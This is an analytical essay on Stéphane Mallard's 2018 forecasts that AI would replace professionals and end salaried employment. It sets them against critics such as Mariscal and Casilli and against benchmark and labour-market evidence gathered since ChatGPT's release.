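# Stéphane Mallard on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

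## What Mallard predicted in 2018

Stéphane Mallard is a French entrepreneur and public speaker. In his 2018 book *Disruption*, he forecast that artificial intelligence would take over the work of highly trained professionals and that salaried employment would disappear. The subtitle lists the book's subjects as artificial intelligence, the end of the *salariat* and augmented humanity. *Salariat* is the French word for salaried employment as a legal status and a way of organising work, so the phrase refers to the end of that status, not of all work. The book appeared about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request) to a mass public. ChatGPT is based on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

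Most of what is on record about Mallard's career comes from promotional pages. According to A-Speakers' *Stéphane Mallard*, an undated profile from a speakers' agency, he learned to code at twelve, took a degree in economics at the Université du Québec à Montréal and a master's at Sciences Po in Paris, and then worked on digital transformation for consulting, financial and technology firms. He founded the company Casual Shake in 2018 and gives talks to businesses, schools and the general public in Europe and the United States. The agency calls him a best-selling author in France but gives no sales figures. Dunod's *Disruption*, the publisher's page for his book, mentions one distinction, that the jury of the Académie des Sciences Commerciales prize took note of the book in 2019.

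The book came out in 2018, the year scholars cite, although the publisher's author page, Dunod's *Stéphane Mallard*, gives July 2019. Vincent Mariscal (2019), in *« Libération » et « fin » du salariat*, cites pages of the book, including page 101, and his paper belonged to a seminar held at the University of Liège on 21 March 2019, four months before Dunod's date. Esteban Martinez (2019) wrote the seminar's general report, *L’entreprise au centre de la construction sociale du salariat*. July 2019 is probably the date of a reprint or a new edition, though Dunod does not explain it.

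### The predictions

By "disruption" Mallard means the replacement of established firms, professions and habits by new technology. Dunod's published table of contents starts with technology, including thought-controlled devices and the AI revolution. It then turns to the upheaval of familiar reference points, with a chapter on the "inevitable death" of the salariat, and finishes with advice. This includes thinking like an entrepreneur rather than a manager and killing your company culture before it kills you. One of the last chapters covers meditation, neuroscience and drugs. On page 2, Mallard writes "Tout est disruptable et tout doit être disrupté" ("Everything can be disrupted and everything must be disrupted"). The line combines a forecast, which can turn out true or false, with an instruction, which can't, and the two are often hard to separate in what follows.

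The page references below come from Mariscal, who researches workplace language at the Université catholique de Louvain. Mariscal criticizes the book and quotes it at some length.

On page 84 Mallard predicts that progress in AI will extend the end of the salariat from unskilled jobs to the most qualified ones: lawyers, doctors, university professors, even heads of companies. These people sell specialised knowledge, and in one chapter title knowledge and expertise are "swept away" by empathy and attention. According to A-Speakers' summary of one of Mallard's talks, professionals hand over what they know when they train algorithms. Once software holds that knowledge, expertise becomes a commodity, and being good at being human starts to count for as much as professional training. The summary is undated and may be later than the book, but it fits the chapter title closely.

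This forecast contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. An AI system might do most of a doctor's diagnosing while the hospital still employs the doctor, or doctors might stop being hospital employees while their expertise remains as scarce as ever.

In the book, an intelligent assistant is software that anticipates a person's requests and deals with companies for that person. The voice assistants of 2018 only responded to commands. Mallard expected their successors to act before the user asked and to answer creatively (pp. 4, 32), in exchanges that would be "directe, fluide, rapide, plaisante et surtout pertinente" (direct, fluid, fast, pleasant and above all relevant). Mariscal objects that human conversation is subjective and full of misunderstanding. Mariscal argues that such software needs people to be wholly predictable, which was already the dream of cybernetics,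 the theory of communication and control that the mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in 1948. Mariscal adds that a machine may one day understand a person perfectly, but a person will never understand the machine that well. Yet Mariscal thought AI would probably fulfil the cybernetic dream in the near future, so the two broadly agreed on what the technology would be able to do.

The assistants matter commercially because they would stand between companies and customers. Companies today can count on customers' habits or their reluctance to spend an evening comparing insurance policies, but an assistant would do the comparing for them. Mallard predicts (p. 87) that companies will have to fight by every means to get the attention of the customer's assistant. He expects the assistant to end the relationship with a company that disappoints, and companies that lose this relationship to disappear.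 A-Speakers describe a similar talk on marketing, in which companies will use AI to reach consumers, consumers will use AI to protect themselves, and marketing may lose some of its power as a result.

Mallard predicts that in the near future being an employee will be "synonyme d'incompétence", and that the least competent workers will be the ones who look for salaried jobs (pp. 94-95). He expects everyone else to live from *micro-intérim digital* (p. 101), roughly "digital micro-temping", meaning short tasks that independent workers receive through platforms modelled on Uber and Airbnb. AI systems would assign the tasks, and algorithms would make each worker's performance directly measurable (p. 6).

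### Why the salariat would end

Mallard's argument starts from the claim that employees accept a lower standard of living than business owners in exchange for security (pp. 91, 94). He attributes this choice to attachment to comfort. The arrangement also has a drawback for the employer, because employees who are paid every month regardless are tempted to put their comfort before the company's success. Mallard regards this as the main weakness of the salariat.

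In Mallard's account, independent workers do not have this problem. They are paid by the task, through a platform (p. 92), and their next task depends on the reputation they built with the last one. Since their income depends entirely on results, their interests match the company's (p. 97). Technology makes this arrangement practical, because a company needs less of the supervision that comes with an employment contract if software can find the right person for each task and measure what that person did.

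Suppose an insurance company pays an in-house lawyer 4,000 euros a month to review contracts, advise colleagues and negotiate with claimants. The company's AI learns from the lawyer's past work and takes over the contract review. The remaining work is irregular, perhaps a hostile negotiation one week and nothing the next, so the company stops paying a monthly salary and posts each task on a platform. The lawyer, now independent, charges 200 euros a task, earning 7,000 euros in a good month with 35 tasks and 3,000 euros in a poor month with 15. If good and poor months alternate, the average is 5,000 euros, which is 1,000 more than the salary. In Mallard's terms, the lawyer used to give up that 1,000 euros to buy security. Clients rate every task, and the platform's software uses the ratings to decide who gets the next one.

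The quotations do not say why anyone would read keeping a salaried post as a sign of incompetence, but what economists call adverse selection could explain it. If the best lawyers leave first, employers will doubt the ability of those who still apply for salaried jobs and will offer them less, and the next best will then leave too. This works only if ability is the main difference between the people who leave and the people who stay. A brilliant lawyer with a mortgage and a sick child has good reasons to want a fixed salary, and an employer who understands this will not draw Mallard's conclusion.

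The arithmetic in the example also depends on there being enough tasks. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks, the lawyer's average falls from 25 a month to 12 or 13, and income falls to about 2,500 euros, well below the old salary. The lawyer now bears that loss, which the insurer would once have had to absorb. The forecast about expert work therefore weakens the forecast about platforms, because the more expertise AI supplies, the less independent experts have to sell. Mallard would presumably answer, as the chapter title does, that clients will pay for empathy and attention, but it is unclear whether they would pay a lawyer's rates for them.

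The alignment of interests is even weaker. A worker paid by the task wants more tasks and good ratings, which only partly matches what the company wants. An insurer, for example, would like fewer disputes, but that would reduce the income of a lawyer who depends on them.

### A forecast without a date

Mariscal gives no dates for these changes, reporting only that Mallard expected the new economy "soon" and expected employees to lose status in a "near future". A-Speakers describes the talks as preparation for "the coming decades", which is also imprecise.

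On 7 December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Mallard spoke in Toulouse at the twentieth-anniversary evening of the Occitanie Garonne branch of Réseau Entreprendre, a French network of business owners who support new entrepreneurs. The network's report gives the day and an audience of 300 but not the year. Occitanie Tribune's *Réseau Entreprendre Occitanie Garonne a 20 ans !* (2021) puts the branch's founding in 2001 and says the party was planned for December 2021. Mallard's subject was entrepreneurs as "the new tightrope walkers". He told them that new technologies were forcing a change in how people understand work and business, and that they should adopt the internet giants' methods, which work but seem counter-intuitive at first. To use those methods, they would have to learn to think against themselves. The published account contains no dated forecast and doesn't mention the salariat,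 so it doesn't show whether he still expected the salariat to end either. The branch would have been an odd place to predict that, since it exists to create jobs by creating employers and counted 3,200 jobs created or saved in its first twenty years.

The prediction's lack of a date beyond the "near future" is a weakness. If someone predicts that half of French workers will be self-employed by 2030, anyone can check the figure that year. But however long salaried employment stays stable, a defender of the book can say that the change is still coming, and calling it "inevitable" makes that answer easier because no delay counts against it. The prediction also has no threshold, so if 60 per cent of workers were employees, some could judge that the salariat was collapsing and others that it was healthy.

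Evidence can still support or undermine parts of Mallard's predictions, even if it can never show that their deadline has passed. If he is right, the share of people in salaried work should fall, and able workers should leave it before others do. The professions he named can also be checked, as can the mechanism he described, in which AI takes over expertise and platforms hand out tasks.

### Mariscal's criticism

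Mariscal had studied about fifty management and communication manuals published between 1981 and 2011, and added *Disruption* to update the analysis. Mariscal first objects that the idea is old. In the 1980s, management writers attacked Taylorism, which separates the people who plan work from those who do it, and promised to "liberate" employees by giving them autonomy and a say in decisions. They presented each new change, first computing and later the internet, as inevitable, and treated people who resisted as conservatives or technophobes. In Mariscal's reading, Mallard does much the same when he dismisses every organisation associated with traditional employment. He also contrasts nimble start-ups with bureaucratic multinationals, yet praises Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, who built multinationals.

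Mallard's one real difference from the older manuals is that he drops the employment relationship and leaves the regulation of work to a market run by algorithms. The manuals advocated looser labour law but kept the relationship, because the employee's subordination to the employer still drove production. According to Mariscal, Mallard's position echoes libertarian and anarcho-capitalist thought since the late 1970s and simply makes it explicit.

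Others were already arguing about the end of the salariat when Mallard's book appeared, so he did not invent the forecast. In *Le salariat*, part of a journal issue on platform capitalism, Bouffartigue, Monchatre and colleagues (2018) asked whether wage employment was dead or alive. Martinez cites a 2013 newspaper interview in which Denis Pennel, head of an international confederation of private employment agencies, said that workers no longer wanted to belong but to choose. We can't infer much from the forecast's age about whether it is true, since people can make a prediction for thirty years before it comes true.

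Mariscal's second, more fundamental objection is that ending the salariat would remove workers' protections but leave them under authority in a less visible form. In law, employees accept an employer's authority in return for limits on working time, guaranteed pay and union rights. Mariscal argues that without the salariat, people would move from subordination to an employer into "subordination totale". Each would compete alone, collective resistance would weaken, and the existing structures of economic power would remain.

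Mallard and Mariscal disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Both expect the worker's interests to align with the company's once income depends on each task. Mallard sees this as a cure for complacency. Mariscal attributes it to need, which for the worker is the wish to consume or, in the worst case, hunger, and for the company is profit.

Mariscal probably overstates the case. A lawyer with six clients on three platforms can refuse a bad job more easily than an employee can refuse an instruction, but a lawyer with one platform and no savings cannot. Independent workers' freedom depends on circumstances like these. A study of management manuals is good evidence of what management writers say but weak evidence of how platform workers live. Martinez addresses the question more directly, noting that some self-employed people depend economically on a single client or contractor and take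 that client's orders without an employee's protections.

The two critics differ on whether the salariat was ending. Mariscal calls the "liberation" of employees a management fiction but thinks that the "end" could happen in the near future. Martinez was not persuaded. Employment had kept growing for decades, partly because more women were in paid work, and International Labour Organization figures showed a growing share of the world's population joining regulated salaried employment. Temporary contracts, involuntary part-time work and dependent self-employment were spreading too, but Martinez follows the sociologist Robert Castel in treating these as falling short of proper employment, not as a step beyond it. In Castel's phrase, the salariat had lost its "consistance" (solidity), but it had not lost its importance. On this view, Mallard misread a real change, in which salaried jobs were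 getting worse but not rarer.

Mariscal returned to the theme in *L'aiguillon de la fin* (2024), which examines a set of books on the future of work whose authors want Uber-style work to replace wage labour and expect empathy to be the only human skill of any value. These views are very close to those in *Disruption*, which may well be one of the books, but the chapter's abstract does not name Mallard or any other author. Mariscal concludes, much as in 2019, that the promised end of wage labour hides stronger forms of alienation than wage labour itself.

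## What Mallard has said since ChatGPT's release

A small search of news coverage, podcasts and conference programmes found no direct statement by Mallard about ChatGPT or large language models. The search did not cover his website, LinkedIn or YouTube, where a professional speaker is most likely to comment. Talks to companies also often go unpublished.

The only sources from after November 2022 are an item in an online fashion magazine, a speakers' agency profile and his publisher's author page. All three are publicity and describe Mallard in the third person. He may have supplied some of the text, but it is evidence of how he was marketed, not of what he thought about any particular AI system.

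### The promotional record

The earliest item is DN-Africa's *Stéphane Mallard announced the opportunities offered by the digital revolution* (2023), which promotes Mallard as a speaker at No Code Day in Paris. The software company Creatio held this conference about automating office work and customer management with tools that require no programming. DN-Africa is a fashion magazine owned by Daniel Nguyen, a fashion photographer and search-engine specialist. The item gives the date 5 November 2023, about eleven months after ChatGPT's release. That day was a Sunday, so it is probably the date of the item and not of the conference.

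Mallard announces nothing in the DN-Africa article, despite its headline, and the article neither quotes him nor describes his talk. Its central passage, on the urgent need to understand disruption and to disrupt oneself "to avoid disappearing", is an English translation of the blurb on Dunod's author page, so it repeats the 2018 thesis in the publisher's words. The only substantial addition is advice that people will need creativity, adaptability and critical thinking. DN-Africa attributes this advice to Mallard but doesn't say whether it comes from the book, a talk or a conversation.

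DN-Africa also credits him with more than 600 talks. He speaks about AI so often that he has very probably discussed ChatGPT with an audience by now, but little of what he says on stage is published. Even for the Toulouse talk in 2021, Réseau Entreprendre published only a few of his sentences.

Dunod's page, in a copy from November 2025, still lists *Disruption* as Mallard's latest title, so he had apparently not published a sequel there that takes account of generative AI, though he could have published one elsewhere. The page also quotes a programme on the television channel C8: "Tout le monde est touché par cette révolution, c'est ça la bonne nouvelle" ("Everyone is affected by this revolution, that's the good news"). Dunod doesn't name the speaker or give a date. Because the quotation is there to promote the book, it more likely dates from the book's release than from the years after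 ChatGPT.

The profile from A-Speakers is just as cheerful. A-Speakers tells potential clients that AI is "booming" and "will disrupt everything", and that Mallard believes technology will make a brighter future for all, with challenges that people can address. It quotes him only on his own talks, each of which is "like reading 50 books within an hour!" Copies of the profile from November 2025 and March 2026 are nearly identical. Much of the biography also matches the one DN-Africa ran in 2023, so at least part of the text is probably older than that. "Booming" could therefore refer to the boom that followed ChatGPT or to an earlier one.

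### Whether the message changed

None of this publicity presents ChatGPT or other generative AI as confirming the book's predictions. But neither DN-Africa nor A-Speakers names any AI system, so we can't infer from the omission whether Mallard makes that argument himself.

There is slightly more evidence about what Mallard emphasizes. In Toulouse, a year before ChatGPT's release, he told entrepreneurs that they were "one step ahead" because they already lived with flexibility, and that everyone had to work on their ability to make their own revolution. DN-Africa's list includes adaptability, which fits that advice, and critical thinking, which fits his call for entrepreneurs to think against themselves.

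Creativity fits less well with Mallard's earlier views. In 2018 he expected intelligent assistants to answer creatively, and he placed the human advantage in empathy and attention, which DN-Africa doesn't mention. If he chose the 2023 list himself, he had shifted from telling people to be good with other people to telling them to have ideas, in the year when millions of people first watched a chatbot write poems and advertising copy. However, creativity, adaptability and critical thinking are stock advice in writing about the future of work, and an unsourced paraphrase in a promotional item is too little to establish that he changed his mind.

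On timelines and employment, the publicity contains no year, number of jobs or share of workers. In March 2026, A-Speakers was still offering to prepare audiences for "the coming decades".

Two of DN-Africa's phrases could be mistaken for new claims by Mallard about employment. It translates the book's subtitle as "the end of employment", which an English reader in 2023 could take as a forecast that AI would leave people without work. That goes further than Mallard's own forecast, and A-Speakers' "end of salaried jobs" is closer to the French. DN-Africa also writes that AI "may signal a transformation in how we earn our livelihoods", which is far more cautious than the "inevitable death" of the salariat in the book's table of contents. Both phrases appear in the same short item, so they probably reflect loose writing at DN-Africa rather than a new position of Mallard's.

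## How the 2018 predictions compare with events since 2022

The comparison that follows is not Mallard's own, and neither are its verdicts on his book. His forecast that AI would replace experts and end salaried work contains three claims that evidence can test separately:

- **Ability:** AI can do expert tasks to a standard that clients would accept.
- **Replacement:** employers use AI in place of the experts they would otherwise pay.
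- **Status:** the work that remains moves from employment contracts to independent ones.

### Whether AI can do expert work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents directly on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own with software tools. Each agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

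In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. That was more than double the 17.9 per cent of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed on 20.8 per cent. Agents had failed at almost all paid work in late 2025, but within about a year that was a weaker reason to dismiss Mallard's forecast.

But the freelancer's work was better on nearly three projects in five. A client can't know in advance which ones, so they still need someone who can tell good work from bad.

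A freelance project also comes with a brief and ends on delivery, whereas an employee often has to work out what colleagues need and which findings matter. So a good score on the index doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary job. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is somewhat closer to everyday office work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent on it, up from 31.4 per cent for Fable 5.1, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent.

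Neither test covers doctors, whom Mallard named. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and current systems can probably do better, since that model is now several generations old. But the test left out a large part of a doctor's job, because someone had already examined each patient and decided which facts to write down.

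Mallard's 2018 forecast of AI's abilities has held up well. He expected AI to reach the most qualified work, even though the assistants on sale then mostly set timers and played music.

### The predicted assistant and today's agents

Mallard predicted an intelligent assistant that would converse fluently, act before its user asked and deal with companies on the user's behalf. ChatGPT brought fluent conversation, and agents can now do some of the dealing. OpenAI lists filling out online forms, organizing a calendar and drafting email summaries among the chores GPT-6 Astra can take on. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scores 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes is fine for a chore left running in the background, but slower than the rapid exchange Mallard imagined.

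Mallard's prediction that software would anticipate users' needs is the one that least matches events since 2022. Chatbots and agents mostly act on instructions, so users tell them what Mallard expected them to work out in advance. This also somewhat weakens Mariscal's objection that such software would need people to be wholly predictable, because a system that handles ordinary language can prompt users for what they want.

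The commercial prediction depended on people routinely letting software choose their suppliers, as well as on the technology. Capable agents are necessary for that, but their existence doesn't show that customers have changed their habits. Companies can use agents too, and OpenAI's list also includes updating customer records, which is a task for the seller.

Current systems also combine the personal assistant and the AI that replaces professionals, which Mallard described separately. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, which is closer to what a contractor with a large staff does than to what the assistant in Mallard's book does.

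### Whether employers are replacing experts

Many employers use generative AI but don't yet get much from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, carried out between February and April 2026. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67 per cent used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Only 31 per cent of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains, and 38 per cent of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more. Firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. If expertise were about to become a cheap commodity, some of them should have expected to charge less.

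Three studies from 2026 examine employment data for signs that AI is replacing workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from a fixed group of American firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a study for the Banque de France, examines the starts and ends of permanent contracts. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* describes that study's data more fully. Statistics Canada used its labour force survey to calculate how often people started and left jobs, as reported in CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

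All three sort occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and compare them since November 2022.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Ages | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US, to June 2026 | Full-time employees | 22–25 | Down about 11% | Up about 10% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France, to March 2026 | New permanent contracts | 21–29 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
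| Statistics Canada, in CityNews Toronto, to August 2026 | Hiring rate | 15–29 | From 3.2% to 3% | From 4% to 3.3% |

The American study's headline figure, a gap of 19 per cent, follows from the first row. If both groups start at 100, the exposed group ends at 89, about 19 per cent below the other group's 110. Total employment in the sample still rose by about 6 per cent, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement. In France, the decline amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. In Canada, youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI threatens least, the reverse of the pattern in the other two countries.

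The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A headcount can fall while hiring holds steady if more people leave, and a hiring rate depends on the size of the workforce as well as the number of new jobs. The Canadian group includes 15-year-olds with their first part-time job, whom the American study leaves out. The American sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys. But a household survey may include too few 22-year-old programmers to detect a change among them.

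Economic conditions matter as well. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, points to US tariffs, changes in immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic. The Canadian hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021. Firms may have hired too many programmers in those years, so the later fall may not be an effect of AI.

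Even within Canada, the result depends on the measure. Bank of Canada economists found that unemployed people had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but workers in both groups lost or left jobs at similar rates.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation for an earlier version of the American results and instead blame the sharp rise in interest rates, which began before ChatGPT's release and could have affected the same occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. Their argument is stronger, but it doesn't settle the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and they call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

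Even if AI caused most of the American gap, the pattern would fit Mallard's forecast poorly. He predicted that lawyers, doctors and professors would lose their position because software had absorbed their knowledge. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and the people losing out are those who haven't yet become experts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI substitutes best for the kind of written knowledge that formal education teaches, and complements what people learn on the job. In their data, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on this unwritten knowledge. Mallard may have correctly predicted that software would absorb professional knowledge but overestimated how much of it was written down.

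SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026), from the think tank of a French business school, gives limited support to Mallard's prediction about empathy. It also predicts that work in the AI era will draw on people's emotional qualities, but it gives equal weight to their cognitive and adaptive ones. The French employment study can't be used to test the prediction, because its method assumes that human interaction is a barrier to AI. The researchers had a language model rate occupations partly on how much they depend on contact with people, so jobs that require empathy counted as less exposed from the start.

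Computer programming provides the strongest evidence for replacement. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in the sector had been declining for two years in both France and the United States while the value it produced kept rising, with the adjustment concentrated among young entrants. This pattern is consistent with replacement, but also with an industry recovering from overhiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect across the economy, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest.

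### Whether work is leaving the salariat

In France's labour force survey, roughly 12 per cent of people in work were self-employed in 2018 and about 13 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The change is in the direction Mallard predicted, but it is small, and most of it came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The survey also changed its method in 2021, which makes a one-point difference hard to interpret. If the share kept rising by a point every five years, employees would remain the majority until about 2200. Mallard would say the change will accelerate, and it may, but there is no sign of it in these figures so far.

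The total also does not separate people who find work through platforms from other self-employed people, such as farmers, shopkeepers and plumbers. Two of the professions he used to illustrate the end of salaried employment already included many self-employed people when he wrote in 2018: most French *avocats* (lawyers who represent clients in court) and many doctors.

The fall in junior hiring is no better as evidence for Mallard, because departures fell too, and the number of employees can therefore stay almost the same. For example, a profession might have 880 employees and 120 self-employed people, with employers hiring 100 people and losing 100 in a normal year. Hiring then falls by 28 per cent, as it did for young people in exposed French jobs, and departures fall by 23 per cent, the corresponding French figure for permanent contracts that ended. Employers now hire 72 people and lose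 77, which leaves 875 employees.

If those five missing employees go into other fields, 875 of the remaining 995 workers are on salaries, or 87.9 per cent instead of 88. If all five become freelancers, the share is 87.5 per cent. After ten such years, with every missing employee turning freelance, 83 per cent would still be on salaries. Those years would be hard for young applicants, who would have 28 fewer openings each year.

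The fall in departures is harder to reconcile with Mallard's predictions, because he expected able people to leave salaried jobs. In the French data, young employees in the most exposed occupations are less likely to leave permanent posts than in 2022. The decline is much smaller, at 6 per cent, in the least exposed occupations. The figures include dismissals as well as resignations, so they don't prove that employees value their posts more, but they still fit poorly with his prediction.

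The American data can't test the status claim. The sample covers only full-time employees, so a 24-year-old who leaves a job to freelance looks the same in the data as one who leaves to live with their parents.

The results on AI's ability also strengthen the worry that independent experts would have less to sell. Mallard expected displaced employees to live on separate projects of the kind in the Remote Labor Index, and AI can already do two-fifths of the projects in that index to a client's satisfaction.

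### Casilli's rival view

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at Télécom Paris, doubts that AI abolishes work on the scale that forecasts like Mallard's assume. In *En attendant les robots* (2019), he argues that automation makes jobs precarious more than it destroys them, mostly by breaking work into small, badly paid tasks that users don't see. People label images, correct transcriptions and rate a chatbot's answers, often through platforms and sometimes for a few cents a task. They have no salary and little protection.

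The platform workers Casilli describes resemble Mallard's but have much less bargaining power. Mallard imagined skilled people whose reputation lets them earn more than they did as employees. A person who labels images for a few cents lacks that advantage, because thousands of others can do the same task and the client never learns the worker's name. Casilli's account therefore supports Mariscal's warning about "subordination totale" with evidence about platform workers, which a study of management manuals could not provide.

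The fall in French permanent hiring could support Casilli if employers replaced some of the lost permanent contracts with temporary jobs, internships or freelance work, because young people would then be doing similar work on worse terms. Bergeaud and colleagues' contract figures cover only permanent hiring, so they can't show whether this happened.

The best reply to Casilli is that AI systems can depend on hidden workers and still remove more work than they create. If a thousand translators lose most of their commissions and fifty people find precarious work rating machine translations, the main effect is the loss of the old work. Programming jobs declined while the sector's output grew, which is at least consistent with this reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding is also consistent with it: young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does the task itself, while it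 was flat or rising where AI assists the worker.

Casilli can answer that payroll data omits the people he writes about, since many work abroad and none appear among an American firm's full-time employees. This objection is fair, so nobody can settle the dispute with the employment figures above. Settling it would require comparing the hours people spend on hidden tasks for AI systems with the hours of work those systems remove.
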